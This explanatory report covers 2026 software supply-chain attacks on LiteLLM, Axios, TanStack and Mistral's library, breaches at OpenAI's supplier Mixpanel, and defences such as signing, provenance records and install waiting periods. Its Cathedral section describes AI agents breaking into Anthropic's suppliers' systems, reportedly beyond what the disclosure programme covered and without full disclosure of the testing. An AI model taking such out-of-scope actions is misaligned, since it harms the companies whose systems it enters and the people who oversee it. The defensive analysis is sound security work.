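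By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases also went through a private repository (a store of code and its history), LiteLLM signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. A token stolen from a build server would then have been of little use to a thief.

### A key that nobody revoked

The October attacker started from a different credential. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. According to GitGuardian, staff noticed and removed the file about three hours later. They also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

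Removing the file did not affect copies that others had already made, and a leaked key works until its owner cancels it.

The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that the attacker used it to find a GitHub token that LiteLLM had given the platform's agents so they could propose changes to code. The token came from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and had no limit on what it could do. An account with permission to propose changes in a few repositories would have been enough. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it does not ask anyone using such a token.

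That evening the attacker added code to internal repositories to make the build pipelines send out their secrets, and obtained two engineers' tokens this way. LiteLLM had 11 days to notice the theft. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the records of the pipeline runs within minutes.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the private release repository take its code from a different source. The first attempt failed because very few people could approve changes to the repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, the GitHub setting that enforces such approvals, and made the change directly. The pipeline now fetched code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

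Publishing should still have required the account on the office laptop. But LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker filled both roles alone, using one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token alone would have allowed the attacker to remove the original rule anyway, so in their view relaxing it mainly made the attack less conspicuous.

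LiteLLM's first account of how the attack began was wrong. During the investigation, the company suspected that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and others reported this. Jensen and Wang's account, published on 23 October, replaces that explanation.

### From publication to removal

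The times below, all in UTC, come from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang.

| 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, of the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
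| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

Several security firms had spotted the malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but the package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and the Docker images stayed up for more than two and a half hours. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry.

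*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. LiteLLM then had about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes, so about a fifth of downloads were of the malicious version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have started to pin versions or to wait before installing new ones, but the comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sources and demand varies with the hour.

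This time the official image was also malicious, because the same pipeline built both the package and the image. General tags such as "latest" also pointed to the malicious image, so a company could receive it without asking for a new version. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

The malware again ran whenever Python started, so even using Python to look for it would trigger it. It also searched the gateway's database for the providers' keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. GitGuardian advises affected users to rebuild their systems from trusted copies, since uninstalling LiteLLM may leave the startup files behind, and to revoke the exposed credentials from a clean machine.

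Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. GitGuardian notes that no source connects the attack with the one in March.

### What signatures and build records prove

LiteLLM had added signatures after March so that users could check where a release came from. To sign a file, a publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but it does not show what the file does.

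Checking an image's signature works well against someone who steals a registry password and replaces the image, because they cannot sign the replacement. In October the attacker did not need to steal the signing key because, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. A user who checked the signature would have seen a valid one.

With Trusted Publishing, a project tells PyPI which automated workflow, in which repository, may publish its package. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI issues a short-lived token. PyPI can also show users an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow published the file. In March, Trusted Publishing would have left no long-lived PyPI token for the malicious scanner to steal, and a direct upload would have lacked the usual attestation. In October, the authorized workflow published the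 malicious release after the attacker had rewritten the workflow's instructions.

Provenance records describe how a file was made. In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about the steps in building software. Each statement identifies the resulting file by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that specifies what a build record should contain, such as the build service, its instructions and the source code. It also grades how hard the record is to forge. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

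A valid record of the highest grade is good evidence that a given service carried out a given build, but it does not prove that the source code was harmless or was the code the user expected. Someone still has to decide which source is acceptable and check the record against that decision.

### Whether users could have caught the October release

Help Net Security reports that the build record for the October image listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as its source. A program that accepted only "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the image. A person reading the record might well have missed the extra hyphen, so the check would have had to be automated before the attack.

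The check would also have relied on the attacker's carelessness. It would have worked in this case but might fail against a more careful attacker. If a workflow writes the name of the source into the record, an attacker who controls the workflow can write the genuine name. A record that the build service writes is harder to falsify, but it may name only the repository that holds the workflow and omit code that a later step downloads from elsewhere.

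Comparing the published package with the project's public source code is more robust. The GitHub source in March and the official source for version 1.107.0 in October were both clean, but the published packages contained code that the source did not. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a mozilla.ai blog post, treats this kind of mismatch as the main warning sign in the March attack.

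| Check | March packages | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the Docker image | None existed, and the image was clean | Valid |
| PyPI attestation | Missing, had LiteLLM already used Trusted Publishing | Would have named the usual workflow |
| Exact name of the source in the build record | No build by the project to record, if the attackers uploaded directly | Wrong by one hyphen |
| Comparison with the official source code | Would have shown the added code | Would have shown the added startup files |

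LiteLLM made this comparison after March, but only for releases that were already out. Doing it for every new release takes some work, because an exact match requires every build to be reproducible, and the October package came in seven builds for different operating systems. Spotting an unexplained startup file is much easier. One registry or security firm could run the comparison for everybody, which is more realistic than expecting thousands of users to do it. An attacker with an owner's token could get around it by changing the official source too, but that change would be public.

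LiteLLM's later changes to signing protect against theft of the signing key. It replaced the key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key. Each signature now comes with a short-lived certificate that identifies the workflow, so an intruder has no permanent key to copy. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), dated 4 December, includes instructions for checking that the certificate names the workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. The malicious October release would probably have passed this check too, because the attacker had altered the pipeline in that repository.

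## OpenAI and the Axios library: when to install an update

Both malicious LiteLLM releases affected people who installed a new version within hours of its publication. On 31 March 2026, a week after the first release, the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran malware in the same way. The malware came with Axios, an open-source JavaScript library for sending web requests, which developers download more than 100 million times a week.

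### How the attacker took over Axios

*Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. Someone posing as a company founder invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting. During the meeting, Saayman saw a notice that something on the computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which was a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine.

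The attacker used Saayman's npm credentials to publish Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and 0.30.4, for users of an older line, about 40 minutes later. Both releases added one dependency, plain-crypto-js, which imitated the name of a real encryption library and installed another trojan (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Users reported the attack on GitHub at about 01:00, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. Another Axios developer contacted npm, which removed both releases at 03:15.

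Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the same group, with medium confidence, to the 2025 attacks on the npm packages debug and chalk.

### The certificate that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI signs its Mac apps with a private key, and a certificate ties that key to the company. When someone opens ChatGPT on a Mac, the operating system checks the signature. Apple also scans apps for malware and approves them, a process called notarization. A thief with the signing key and the notarization credentials could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

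OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a GitHub Actions workflow with access to a signing certificate and notarization material ran Axios 1.14.1, which contained malware. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the workflow ran the malware and loaded the certificate. The company found no altered software, no unexpected notarizations and no sign that anyone had reached user data.

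OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, because a small chance of fake apps under its name was worse than the trouble of an update. It first stopped new notarizations under the old certificate, so that Macs would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI could then wait until 8 May to revoke the certificate. Revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing genuine apps that carried the old signature.

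OpenAI blamed two settings in the workflow. The workflow called an action (a ready-made step) by a floating tag, which can be moved to a different version, instead of by the hash of one specific version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore very new releases.

The lack of a minimum package age was probably the more important fault. A hash locks the action's own code, but some actions download the newest versions of their dependencies each time they run. Axios 1.14.1 was on npm for less than three hours, so a 12-hour minimum would have blocked it however the workflow requested it.

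### The May attacks on TanStack and mistralai

OpenAI then began introducing minimum release ages across the company. It had not finished six weeks later, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, reports that the uploads on 11 May took six minutes. The attackers had inserted their own code into TanStack's build pipeline and taken a short-lived publishing token from its memory. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, points out that the packages therefore came with valid SLSA Level 3 build records.

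The malware was a worm that used each victim's stolen credentials to infect other packages the victim maintained. It infected about 170 packages, including mistralai, the Python library for using the French company Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) traced the infection to a developer's computer. The infected version, 2.4.6, stayed on PyPI for about three hours and stole credentials on Linux machines when a program loaded it. The malicious npm versions of Mistral's libraries did nothing because they referred to a file that did not exist. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API instead of using the library.

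In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI traced its own infection to TanStack and did not mention mistralai. The malware ran on two employees' computers that had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. It copied a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced its certificates again and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

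OpenAI had already chosen the right defence, but the worm got in because the company had not yet applied it to every computer. Other companies fared worse. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a ransom demand, although the intruders reached only the company's GitHub environment.

### Pins, lockfiles and waiting periods

Developers usually specify a range of package versions, such as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later, but below 2", rather than one exact version. The package manager picks the newest version that fits and does the same for every transitive dependency. It records the exact version of each package, and usually its hash, in a lockfile.

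When someone installs the project from the lockfile, the package manager downloads the versions listed there and checks their hashes. A new malicious release has no effect because the lockfile doesn't list it. It can enter the project only when a developer or an automated tool updates the lockfile and the package manager looks for the newest versions again.

A waiting period, which many tools call a cooldown, hides releases younger than a set age. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives an invented example. A project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, while 1.80.8 is malicious and came out yesterday. An ordinary update installs 1.80.8, but with a one-week wait the same command installs 1.80.6.

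These defences have gaps. A hash shows only that a file matches the one the developer first locked, so a developer who updates while the malicious version is available will record that version's hash in the lockfile. Mistral warns that a bad version can remain in lockfiles, caches and container images after the registry has removed it. A developer who installs a package by hand, outside the project, may bypass both the lockfile and the waiting period.

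Even the age of a release can be misleading. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these tools, reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, measures an action's age from the date of the underlying code change. Code written 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait.

Few projects used waiting periods at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, adopted its waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the general waiting periods that projects kept, 64% were seven days. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, which will probably increase the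 use of waiting periods more than advice would.

### A day, three days or a week

Waiting even a short time before installing updates would have stopped most known attacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have stopped 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have stopped 40. The longest known time online was two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

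The sample covers only attacks that used stolen credentials, and it leaves out undiscovered ones. Other kinds of attack can last longer. William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay popularised waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that two lasted a week or more.

Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes, and LiteLLM needed an urgent one in April 2026. Its gateway pasted the caller's API key into a database command, so an attacker could send a "key" containing another command and read the database without logging in. This SQL injection flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-42208. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* dates the fixed version, 1.83.7, to 19 April.

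*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on the LiteLLM gateway observed by the security company Sysdig. LiteLLM published an advisory in its own repository on 20 April, and GitHub's global database, which feeds tools such as Dependabot, listed it at 16:17 UTC on 24 April. The first attack Sysdig saw came 36 hours and 7 minutes after that listing. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold the gateway's keys, the model providers' credentials and the server's settings. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker obtained a working key.

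The table compares a one-day wait with a seven-day wait. Its last two rows describe the same repair. A package manager counts the wait from the day of the release, but a cautious team may start counting only when it hears of the flaw.

| Case in 2026 | Period of danger | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM, 24 March | On PyPI for 2 h 32 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
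| Malicious Axios 1.14.1, 31 March | On npm for 2 h 54 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Malicious mistralai, 12 May | On PyPI for about 3 h | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Malicious LiteLLM, 21 October | On PyPI for 1 h 44 min | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM repair, counted from the release on 19 April | First known attack on 26 April at 04:24 | Ready on 20 April, about six days early | Ready on 26 April, probably hours too late |
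| LiteLLM repair, counted from the listing on 24 April | First known attack on 26 April at 04:24 | Ready 12 hours early | Ready on 1 May, more than five days late |

A package manager set to wait three days after a release would have accepted this repair as soon as GitHub listed the flaw, because the repair was already five days old. That depended on the gap between repair and announcement, which attackers can also use to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. LiteLLM worries that AI agents now make this easy. After the October attack, it announced that it would distribute repairs for the most severe flaws through a private registry first and publish them later. Organisations without access to that registry will then unknowingly run the flawed version for longer.

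Some companies were slow for another reason. Many security teams rely on the public CVE catalogue, which did not list the flaw until 8 May, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). That was 12 days after the first known attack.

### A fast lane for security fixes

The usual approach is to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes immediately. Attackers can try to exploit that exception by describing malware as an urgent fix, so the exception is safe only if developers require reliable evidence that an update is a security fix.

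Release notes are poor evidence that an update fixes a security flaw, because whoever publishes the package writes them. Dependabot relies instead on GitHub's advisory database, and its security updates skip the waiting period. An attacker with a stolen npm password can publish a new version of Axios but cannot add an entry to that database. Someone who controls the project's GitHub account could publish a false advisory on GitHub, but GitHub reviews advisories before Dependabot acts on them. This review may explain why LiteLLM's advisory took almost four days to reach the database.

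An attacker can get around this by waiting for a genuine advisory. Suppose version 1.5 of a package has a flaw, 1.6 fixes it, and the attacker publishes a malicious 1.7 an hour later. A tool that lifts the wait for the whole package may then install 1.7. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, seems vulnerable to this attack because it lifts the wait for a package whenever the installed version has an advisory.

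Axios shows how such an exception could go wrong. The package manager pnpm has an optional policy that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for earlier releases. The policy blocked Axios version 0.30.3, which the real maintainers had published by hand. A user who responded by exempting Axios altogether would also have let in the attacker's version, 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages, and recommends exempting a single exact version instead.

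In the same study, pnpm's policy flagged the malicious releases in only five of the 12 attacks, and it also rejected a genuine security fix. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed an older release line by hand. The policy treats that version, 6.3.1, as a possible takeover, and 994 of the repositories in the study exempt it by number. The TanStack malware, by contrast, came with valid build records.

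So a person, or at least a separate scanner, should check what changed before a fix skips the wait. This is often quick. LiteLLM's fix replaced the pasted text with a safe form of database query, whereas the malicious Axios releases added a new package unrelated to any fix. New dependencies need particular care because Dependabot turns off the waiting period in the package managers pnpm and Yarn when it prepares a security update. If that setting covers everything the update installs, a genuine fix could bring in a brand-new dependency without the wait.

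A company can also protect a flawed component before installing the fix. Clark suggests blocking requests whose key contains quotation marks or database commands, and keeping the gateway off the public internet. Either step would have stopped the attacks Sysdig saw.

### If everybody waited

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting to install an update works only because other people install it first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, the argument goes, nobody would install the malware for that week, and then everyone would install it at once.

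In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a discussion on the forum site Lobsters, Woodruff replied that security companies find most of this malware by scanning new packages and have a commercial reason to be quick. He accepts that users free-ride on those companies, but disagrees that someone has to be hacked before the malware is found.

Recent cases mostly support Woodruff. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. A scanner from another company, Socket, flagged the malicious Axios dependency in six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's blog post *Three hours was the good outcome*. Nothing automatically blocked the Axios release after that, so even a perfect scanner helps only those who have not yet installed the package. LiteLLM's March release fits the argument less well, since users reported it to PyPI.

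Scanners also miss some malware. AWS describes malware that stays inactive unless it finds signs of a real developer's computer, and packages that download their harmful code from a server months after release. In March 2025, the group behind the Axios attack put malicious code into a little-used package, typo-crypto. The code ran only when the program received one particular input, and Amazon found it a year later while investigating the Axios attack. No practical waiting period would have kept it out, and if waiting becomes universal, more attackers will presumably build delays into their malware.

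The free-rider essay proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue while scanners and volunteers examine it, before anyone can download it. Debian Linux already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition. A queue would protect people who never set a waiting period, including those who install packages by hand. It would also notify maintainers of releases they had not made, which could have exposed the Axios attack before it harmed anyone. But it would delay urgent fixes for everybody, so the registry would need a faster process for them and staff to decide which releases qualify. One expert team is more likely to judge this well than thousands of separate projects, and the main obstacle is funding.

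### How often this happens

Counts of malicious packages differ enormously because they include different things.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Cases that made the news | One or two a month by August 2026, up from one or two a year |
| Santos-Grueiro | Attacks on established npm packages | 33 incidents involving 1,654 packages, April 2023 to September 2026 |
| Kaspersky | Malicious packages its researchers detected | 19,484 in 2025, up 37% from 14,197 in 2024 |
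| Sonatype | Malicious packages across several registries | 16,279 in a single quarter |

Business Standard reported the figures from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and ITPro's *Developers face a torrent of malware threats as malicious open source packages* gives those from Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools. Raw package counts are a poor measure of the danger to a company that uses well-known libraries, because attackers can create worthless packages by the thousand. AWS found more than 150,000 in one campaign to farm cryptocurrency tokens.

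Santos-Grueiro's count comes closest to measuring the risk in this section. It includes a package only if at least three apparently clean versions appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one, and if npm removed at least one malicious version. It treats attacks on three or more packages in quick succession as one incident, so a worm is not counted hundreds of times. The result is an average of just under one incident a month on npm alone.

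Ordinary flaws are far more numerous. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 in less than a year. The number of exploited flaws has about doubled along with the total, but it covers all kinds of software and is not directly comparable with the npm incidents.

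No team can review every fix in a year like this, and most fixes can wait three days. The urgent ones repair flaws that outsiders can reach. In April, a company with its LiteLLM gateway on the public internet had to act within 36 hours of GitHub's listing, while one whose gateway accepted only internal traffic could have waited with much less risk.

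## Vendor software: breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

A waiting period doesn't help with software that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier installs the updates and the customer has no file to pin. Companies rent much of their business software this way, for jobs such as counting website visitors, tracking sales and paying staff. These products usually aren't involved in running a model, but they hold data about the people who build and use it. Outsiders gained access to such data at OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel in 2025 and at Anthropic in 2026.

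### What Mixpanel held about OpenAI's users

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to record how people used platform.openai.com, where developers manage their API accounts. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces the breach at Mixpanel to a fraudulent text message and reports that Mixpanel says it serves more than 11,000 companies.

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* reports that the company detected this text-message phishing on 8 November 2025. The next day, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had exported customer data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but neither company gives the date. Mixpanel shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

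The stolen data could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser and operating system, the site the user had come from, and OpenAI's ID numbers for the user or organisation. The attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI therefore saw no need for users to change their passwords or keys, but warned them about phishing. A phishing email can look genuine if it includes a developer's name and the correct organisation ID.

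OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it. It began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for them. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the developer site. It had already notified them along with everyone else affected.

OpenAI stressed, correctly, that nobody had breached its own systems, but the users had given their details to OpenAI, and most had probably never heard of Mixpanel. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that Mixpanel shared no technical information about the intrusion, which had affected several of its customers.

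### Cathedral's agents in Anthropic's business systems

Four former staff members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. In early October, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other firms' business software. On 26 October, The Washington Post reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings. The table combines the accounts in Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, and Yildirim (2026), *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

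| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records, but no Claude conversations, source code or model weights |
| How long it took | Under 12 hours | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
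| Cathedral's conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It did not disclose all its testing |
| Importance | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

The two descriptions of the data are compatible, since an HR system would normally hold salaries and job offers, but Anthropic's is vaguer. The Slack messages may have been the most sensitive part, because staff use Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss unreleased work.

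TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes human researchers who failed for days before AI agents succeeded. The target also changed, from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers' products, so the 12-hour figure is weak evidence that agents are better than people at breaking in, and somewhat better evidence that the suppliers' products were easier to breach than Anthropic's own.

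Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) objects that detecting the agents did not stop them from reaching salaries and transcripts. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed their repairs. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

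Nobody has publicly named the suppliers, which keeps attackers from targeting other customers but leaves those customers unsure whether they were exposed. The closest thing to an outside assessment comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Post. He considered the discovery serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software much better.

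### Whether Cathedral followed the rules

News reports agree that Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws, but the programme may not have covered the suppliers' products. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded systems owned or run by other companies, including Anthropic's service providers, and the same exclusion was still in place in May 2026.

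The exclusion makes sense because a customer cannot give strangers permission to attack its supplier's servers. If it still applied in October, Cathedral needed the suppliers' permission, and whether Cathedral had any is not publicly known. Anthropic's reported complaint is only that Cathedral failed to disclose everything it had done.

Anthropic's bug-bounty rules in June 2026 also barred researchers from sharing a flaw with third parties or the public without its written permission. An unnamed official told the Post that Cathedral's report had circulated among federal agencies by late October. It is also not known whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

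Cathedral otherwise behaved as security researchers should, reporting the flaws to Anthropic and to the software's makers, the only ones who could fix them. An intrusion at OpenAI in July ended more amicably. Infobae reports that three researchers from Hacktron AI started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI use, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

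Both sides have a reason to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-driven security to the US government, and Infobae says a frightening report is its best advertising. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public. The flaws were evidently real, because the suppliers fixed them. The dispute is about how much Cathedral saw, how much it disclosed and how much the flaws mattered.

### What a customer can do about software it cannot repair

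A customer can send the supplier less data. Mixpanel tracked how people moved around a website, which does not require their names. OpenAI could have given each visitor a random number without sharing the list that matched numbers to people. Mixpanel could still have recognised returning visitors, and the thief would have got no email addresses. The numbers should be different for each supplier, so that someone who steals data from two of them cannot easily match the records.

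A weak supplier can leak only what it holds or can reach, and Mixpanel had no chats or API keys. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, which sells security services, therefore went too far when he told TechRadar that a company's security can be no better than that of the weakest supplier it connects to.

Restricting access matters most for products that connect to other products. A company usually connects two services by giving one a token for the other, and the token may allow much more than the job requires. A tool that posts sales figures in one Slack channel does not need to read every channel. LiteLLM granted too much access when it gave its coding agents a GitHub token with an owner's full permissions.

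Suppliers also set limits that may not suit the customer. In May 2025 Slack's terms barred outside applications from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train language models. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner*, a critical commentary, reports that the search company Glean could no longer keep Slack messages in its permanent index. A breach at Glean would then presumably expose fewer messages, but customers who wanted the index lost it.

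In June 2026 Slack and Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which lets Claude read a channel's history and keep a memory of it. Tech Trenches argues that this is the same exposure Slack had barred, except that Claude is now the reader. But customers have some say, because Claude needs an administrator's permission to learn from other channels and connected systems. For a company worried about breaches, that setting matters more than why Slack chose Anthropic.

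A contract can require prompt notice of a breach. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the data 16 days after learning of the export, and until then OpenAI could not be sure which users to warn. A useful clause would set one deadline for the first warning and another for a list of the people affected. Laws can also impose duties, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does on makers of digital products.

Dropping a vendor is the last resort, and it works better for some products than others. OpenAI could drop its analytics supplier without interrupting ChatGPT, though this did not recover the stolen data. Replacing a payroll system or moving years of Slack messages takes far longer, and the supplier of a model bought as a service may end the arrangement itself. Anthropic switched off the affected products until their makers had repaired them, which is a sensible middle course for a company that can manage without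 them for a while.

None of these measures lets the customer read or repair the code. Anthropic has some of the best tools for finding software flaws, yet it had to wait for its suppliers. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, but it covers flaws in closed software only if Anthropic had permission to look for them. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another security vendor, told TechRadar that someone independent should verify that the routes into Anthropic are closed. Fredde's company stands to gain from such checks, but the advice is sound because customers would otherwise have to rely on the supplier's word.

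### Whether closed products are safer than open source

Sellers of closed software often argue that paying customers get support, a company accountable for faults, and releases checked by paid staff. The argument has some merit, since an attacker needed only one maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of Axios, and unpaid maintainers have no duty to respond to anyone.

But paid staff can also miss an attack. In 2020, thousands of customers of the software company SolarWinds installed signed updates that contained a backdoor. A company accountable for a fault may also say very little about it, as Mixpanel's customers found.

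Supporters of open source reply that anyone can inspect the code, and that users can fix a flaw without waiting for the maker and keep using the software if the maker goes out of business. In the LiteLLM attacks, comparing the malicious packages with the public source code would have exposed them. Buyers of a closed product usually have no source code to compare it with. However, no team has time to read all the open-source code it uses, so the right to inspect it is less useful than it sounds.

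Users' ability to repair software themselves is becoming more valuable as researchers give makers less time to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, starting with reports made in January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move from 90 days to 30 by January 2028. Deadlines put pressure on both open and closed projects, but if the maker misses one, users of an open library can write or commission a fix, while customers of a closed product can only block the attack or switch the product off.

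Hosted software, whether open or closed, has an advantage here because the supplier can repair every customer's copy at once. By contrast, when LiteLLM fixed its database flaw in April, each company that ran its own gateway had to install the new version itself.

Comparative studies do not settle whether open-source software is patched faster than closed-source software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that open-source projects released fixes faster than closed-source vendors. They also found that publishing a flaw made a prompt fix more likely, which supports disclosure deadlines. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages and concluded that a developer's own policy affected patching more than whether the code was open. Both studies predate AI tools that find thousands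 of flaws, so they are poor guides to how quickly flaws are fixed today.

Recent counts of software flaws do not show whether closed code has more of them than open-source code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. The larger figure comes from many organisations examining whatever software they chose, and neither figure accounts for how much code they searched.

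Commercial and open-source software are also hard to compare cleanly because most commercial products contain open-source code. ChatGPT's Mac app is a closed product, but the process that signed it ran the malicious version of Axios, an open-source library. Buyers of closed software can therefore face the risks of both kinds, and may not know which libraries it contains without a software bill of materials.

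Open-source software can also come as a hosted service. Cypress, which makes software-testing tools, traced an exposure of its customers' data to a previously unknown flaw in Metabase Cloud, the hosted version of an analytics tool that also has an open-source edition. Companies that run the open-source edition themselves can read and change the code, but Cypress used Metabase's servers, so it depended on Metabase to fix the flaw, much as OpenAI had depended on Mixpanel.

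## Downloaded models: hidden code and hidden behaviour

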